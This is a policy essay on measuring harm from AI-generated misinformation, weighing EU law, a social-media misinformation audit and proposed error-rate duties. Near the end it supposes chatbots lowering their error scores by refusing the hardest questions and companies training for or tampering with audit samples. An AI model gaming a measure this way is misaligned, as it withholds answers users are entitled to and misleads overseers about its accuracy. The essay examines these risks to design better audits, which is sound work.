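Companies hold most of the figures needed to estimate harm on a single topic. Researchers can ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers, but only the company knows how many people asked the same thing and what they were told. EU regulators can already demand some of these records, although neither of the EU's two main laws for AI services requires a company to publish how often its AI gives wrong answers.

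*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) opens with a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and bromide poisoning put him in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about his ChatGPT conversation only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve it. A chatbot's answer leaves no record outside the company that runs it, whereas a doctor's bad advice leaves an entry in the patient's chart and a harmful drug generates official reports of side effects.

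DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to access their own health conversations with AI, so that they can show them to a doctor. They also want companies to report harmful exchanges, including those flagged internally, to a system like the one for reporting drug side effects. Such reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could see.

Both measures would have helped in the bromide case, but they would miss most diffuse harm, as other complaints do. Without usage figures, they are also of little use for estimating risk. The paper argues that companies are unlikely to report cases when doing so is against their interest, so it also calls for independent researchers to have continuous access to the systems people actually use, in every language those systems support.

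### What only the companies know

The most useful records correspond to gaps in the chain from errors to effects.

| What the company holds | What it would help to measure | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions on each topic | Where people rely on AI | Monthly totals, leaving out very small groups |
| How often each answer appeared | Exposure | Counts for groups of similar answers |
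| The answers people received | Error rates in real use | A random sample without personal details, on secure computers |
| Dates of corrections and model changes | How long errors last | A public log |
| Complaints and internal warnings | Harm that somebody noticed | Anonymised case reports |

Privacy is a serious obstacle, because people type names, symptoms and family problems into chatbots. A recent dispute over search data shows how regulators might handle it. In July 2026 the EU adopted binding rules that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and search chatbots (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The rules come from the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. The data includes rankings, queries, clicks and views (Southern, 2026, *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data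 In Europe*). Recipients will get daily records with a rough location (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

The dispute over unique queries in that last title also affects how errors are measured. Deleting rare questions protects privacy, since a rare question can identify the person who asked it, but it can also hide errors, because chatbots are more likely to be wrong about obscure subjects. Suppose 60 percent of questions are common and get wrong answers 5 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent are rare and get wrong answers 15 percent of the time. The true error rate is 9 percent, but an auditor who sees only the common questions will report 5 percent.

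Google's rivals are getting this data so they can compete with Google, so researchers would need a separate legal basis. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned the Commission in May that the proposed method might not adequately anonymise data in other circumstances. Chatbot conversations are probably harder to anonymise than search queries because they are longer and more personal. Letting researchers study a small sample on secure computers would carry less risk than sending daily records to many companies.

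### What European law already requires

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess the "systemic risks" of their services (Article 34), reduce those risks (Article 35) and pay for independent audits. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study the risks (Article 40(4)), and other researchers can request publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)).

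In 2024, Wachter and colleagues doubted that the EU's Digital Services Act would apply to ChatGPT at all. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

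It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. If it doesn't count, the rules would cover a wrong drug dose that ChatGPT found through search, but perhaps not one it gave from its training.

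Google's AI Overviews appear inside a search engine that the act already covers. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether they threaten media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. The investigation shows that researchers can use Article 40 to study AI answers, though it does not address whether the overviews are accurate. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS called this access helpful but imperfect.

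The act's list of risks includes harm to public health, elections and fundamental rights. That list easily covers AI answers that misstate a dose or a voting deadline, but not ones that give the wrong year for a museum's opening. Wachter and colleagues also point out that the act does not oblige platforms or search engines to look for and fix incorrect outputs. OpenAI could therefore write a risk assessment that discusses accuracy at length without giving an error rate.

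The EU's other main law, the AI Act, regulates the models themselves. Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested them (Article 53). Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, also have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Article 55). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

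These powers are strong, but the duties they enforce are poorly suited to diffuse harm. A duty to report serious incidents misses the same harms as an incident database. Training computation is also a poor guide to exposure, since a small model behind a popular search engine may mislead more people than a large one that few people use. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI output as artificial, which could make its prevalence easier to estimate. But Wachter and colleagues note that such a mark doesn't show whether the text is true.

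### The nearest thing to a working system

The EU has made more progress in measuring misinformation on social media. Its Code of Conduct on Disinformation became part of the Digital Services Act framework in February 2025 and took effect under the act that July. The code calls for structural indicators, which measure the information people see, such as the share that is false, rather than what companies say they have done to reduce misinformation.

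Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports an independent attempt to measure disinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback led the group of fact-checkers and university researchers who did the study.

1. They searched for posts from October 2025 using about 100 keywords per language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. This produced about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.
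2. A language model removed irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip.
3. They drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, weighted by views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people saw.
4. A professional fact-checker labelled every post, and a second one independently checked 100 of each 500. The margins of error include disagreement between the two.

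The main indicator is

*prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)*

where unverifiable posts are mostly opinions.

| Platform | Prevalence of misinformation (95% interval) | Share of misinformation with AI images or video |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
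| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. TikTok's figure of about a quarter covers only five contentious topics, and half the keywords were ambiguous or typical of false claims, so it doesn't describe the platform as a whole. The formula also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood. Including those posts in the denominator would lower TikTok's figure to about 19 percent. Science Feedback's broader measure, which counts them as harmful alongside misinformation, gives 43 percent.

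The trend is more reliable because the team used the same method in spring 2025. Prevalence rose from about 20 to 25 percent on TikTok and from about 8.5 to 12 percent on YouTube, but changed little on the other platforms.

The results are a lower bound for AI-made misinformation, because the fact-checkers looked only for artificial images and video and didn't count AI-written text. Only 16.5 percent of the AI-made misinformation they found carried a visible label. The platform figures (14 percent on TikTok, 1.8 on Facebook and 0.9 on YouTube) are probably each platform's contribution to that total, since they add up to almost exactly 16.5. They can't be the platforms' own labeling rates, as described, because the overall rate can't be higher than every platform's rate.

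The project also shows how weak a right to data can be in practice. The team asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts under Article 40(12), and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, which took more work to use. In January 2026 the team filed six requests for internal records of what the platforms pay accounts that spread misinformation, and it had received no replies by the time it published in March.

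The same design would work for AI answers if companies supplied a random sample of the answers people had received. If fact-checkers checked 500 answers and found errors in 9 percent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. To detect a fall from 9 to 8 percent, they would need about 12,200 answers in each round. The audit would not need the keywords used in the social media study, because the company could sample from all the answers it had shown.

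### Proposals for new duties

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to draw on a wide range of sources, instead of favouring whatever claim appears most often in their training data, and report publicly on how they do it. On contentious subjects, they would have to consult the people affected.

Some courts have moved in this direction. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Google after its autocomplete function linked a businessman's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Google had to act once it knew of a violation and prevent repeats, but it did not have to filter suggestions in advance. DeVerna and colleagues report that in May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements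 and held that telling users to check the results did not remove Google's responsibility. That ruling is preliminary and contested. Both cases also involved claimants whose reputations had suffered, and defamation law does not cover errors that harm no one's reputation, such as a wrong date for a hunting season.

Smuha tries to solve this problem with three mechanisms from environmental law: mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent public monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to the courts without proof of personal harm. The Digital Services Act has since introduced something like the first two for very large services. But it gives data rights to researchers, whereas Smuha's proposal would let ordinary citizens and associations demand the information and challenge harmful practices. Claimants would not need to have noticed a loss or suffered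 a large one, which would avoid the knowledge gap and threshold problems.

In *Information*, another chapter of the book on cumulative environmental harm, Nelson (2025) argues more broadly that law has to perform four linked functions. Conceptualisation means deciding what to protect and how much change is acceptable. Information means gathering and sharing evidence about the condition of what is being protected and the threats to it. Intervention means changing behaviour to keep the harm within limits. Coordination means getting governments and others to work together.

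Judged this way, Europe has concentrated on information and neglected conceptualisation. Science Feedback can report that 25 percent of certain posts on TikTok are misinformation, but no official has said what share is acceptable or what happens above it. Nelson describes two ways a worsening trend can lead to action. A law may expressly require it, or campaigners, journalists and auditors may press for it. A health agency could decide that at most 1 percent of AI answers about children's doses may be dangerously wrong. A company that exceeded the limit would have to show a fixed, approved text until its answers improved.

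Nelson also argues that rules should be "information-making, not just information-taking". Environmental agencies have often relied on whatever data already existed. AI regulators could make the same mistake by waiting for companies to volunteer figures. They could instead require companies to start saving a random sample of their AI systems' answers each month, because nobody will be able to reconstruct a baseline later without those samples.

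### Dividing responsibility

A single limit on error rates would treat providers of different sizes very differently. Here is an invented market:

| Provider | Answers a day | Error rate | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large company | 80 million | 5% | 4 million |
| One medium company | 15 million | 10% | 1.5 million |
| A hundred small services together | 5 million | 20% | 1 million |

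If regulators capped the error rate at 8 percent, the total number of wrong answers would fall from 6.5 million to 5.6 million, but the large company wouldn't have to change anything, even though it produces over 60 percent of them. Capping the number of wrong answers per company could raise the total by 1.5 million if the large company met the cap by turning away an eighth of its users' questions and people took them to the small services. Dividing a fixed total of wrong answers among companies, as officials do with phosphorus in a lake, would penalise a company for being popular even when it is the most accurate.

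Regulators would do better to base the duty to measure on a company's audience size and the duty to be accurate on its error rate. Large companies would pay for regular sampling because each affects many people. Every service would have to meet a basic standard, such as correcting errors that users report. The "general environmental duties" that Nelson describes are a precedent for this standard, since they apply to all activities regardless of size.

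Regulators still need to watch small services as a group. Twenty chatbots with 40 million EU users each would all be too small for the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, just as small building projects can avoid a full environmental review. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, even experts who take small environmental harms seriously often have little information about how much those harms matter. A regulator could sample a few of the chatbots' answers every month and publish one figure for the whole group.

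Some contributors to AI misinformation will never report on themselves. Nelson observes that regulated firms are usually best placed to measure their own operations, but that governments have to look for unlawful activity, with help from volunteers. Governments would likewise have to look for propaganda networks that spread AI misinformation. People who run an open model on their own computers are even harder to monitor because, as DeVerna and colleagues point out, nobody else can see those conversations.

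Several parties may also contribute to the same false belief, as when a content farm publishes an error and a search summary repeats it. Regulators can start with whichever party can prevent the most harm at the least cost, without deciding how much blame each deserves. That party will often be the search company, because one change to its system affects every later answer.

### Objections to official measurement

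The most obvious danger is that officials end up deciding what is true. A government could choose topics that embarrass its opponents, or fund only fact-checkers who agree with it. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true, and that the duty they propose concerns how a company investigates and justifies claims. Their approach helps with philosophy and politics, where one official answer would be absurd, but measuring an error rate still requires somebody to mark answers right or wrong.

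A regulator can reduce the danger by starting with questions that have clear answers, such as what dose users received or whether a company met a deadline, and by having several independent teams classify the content. The teams should publish their labels and how often they disagreed. In Science Feedback's results, TikTok's score is 25 percent or 43 percent depending on whether harmful content includes borderline and abusive posts. The case for attaching a fine to a category weakens as the category requires more judgement.

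A related concern is freedom of speech, since most false statements are legal. Requiring a company to disclose its error rate does not ban any statement, and is much less intrusive than requiring it to remove false ones. But a company that fears a bad score may stop answering questions on disputed subjects, so people would lose accurate answers as well as false ones.

Refusals can also make the score misleading. Suppose a chatbot gets 9 of 100 questions wrong, then starts declining the 20 hardest, including 6 of those 9. Its error rate falls from 9 percent to below 4, but users have lost 14 correct answers. An auditor should therefore report refusals and important omissions alongside errors.

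Companies can also train for the test, or withdraw the answers that failed it, as Microsoft did with Bing's summaries after NPR's test. A fixed list of questions makes this easier, whereas a company can prepare for a random sample of last month's real conversations only by improving its answers generally. It could still tamper with the sample. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, describes a similar complaint about the search data rules, under which rivals have to pass external audits but Google reports its own costs and filtering. As a safeguard, auditors could ask questions through ordinary accounts and check that those conversations appear in the company's records.

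Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Science Feedback's design involves checking 12,000 posts per round and checking 2,400 of them a second time. If each check takes ten minutes, a round takes 2,400 hours, or about a year and a half of work for one person. Medical answers would take longer and need more expensive experts, but the bill would still be small next to the cost of running a service with 45 million users. It could ruin a start-up, which is another reason to tie the duty to audience size.
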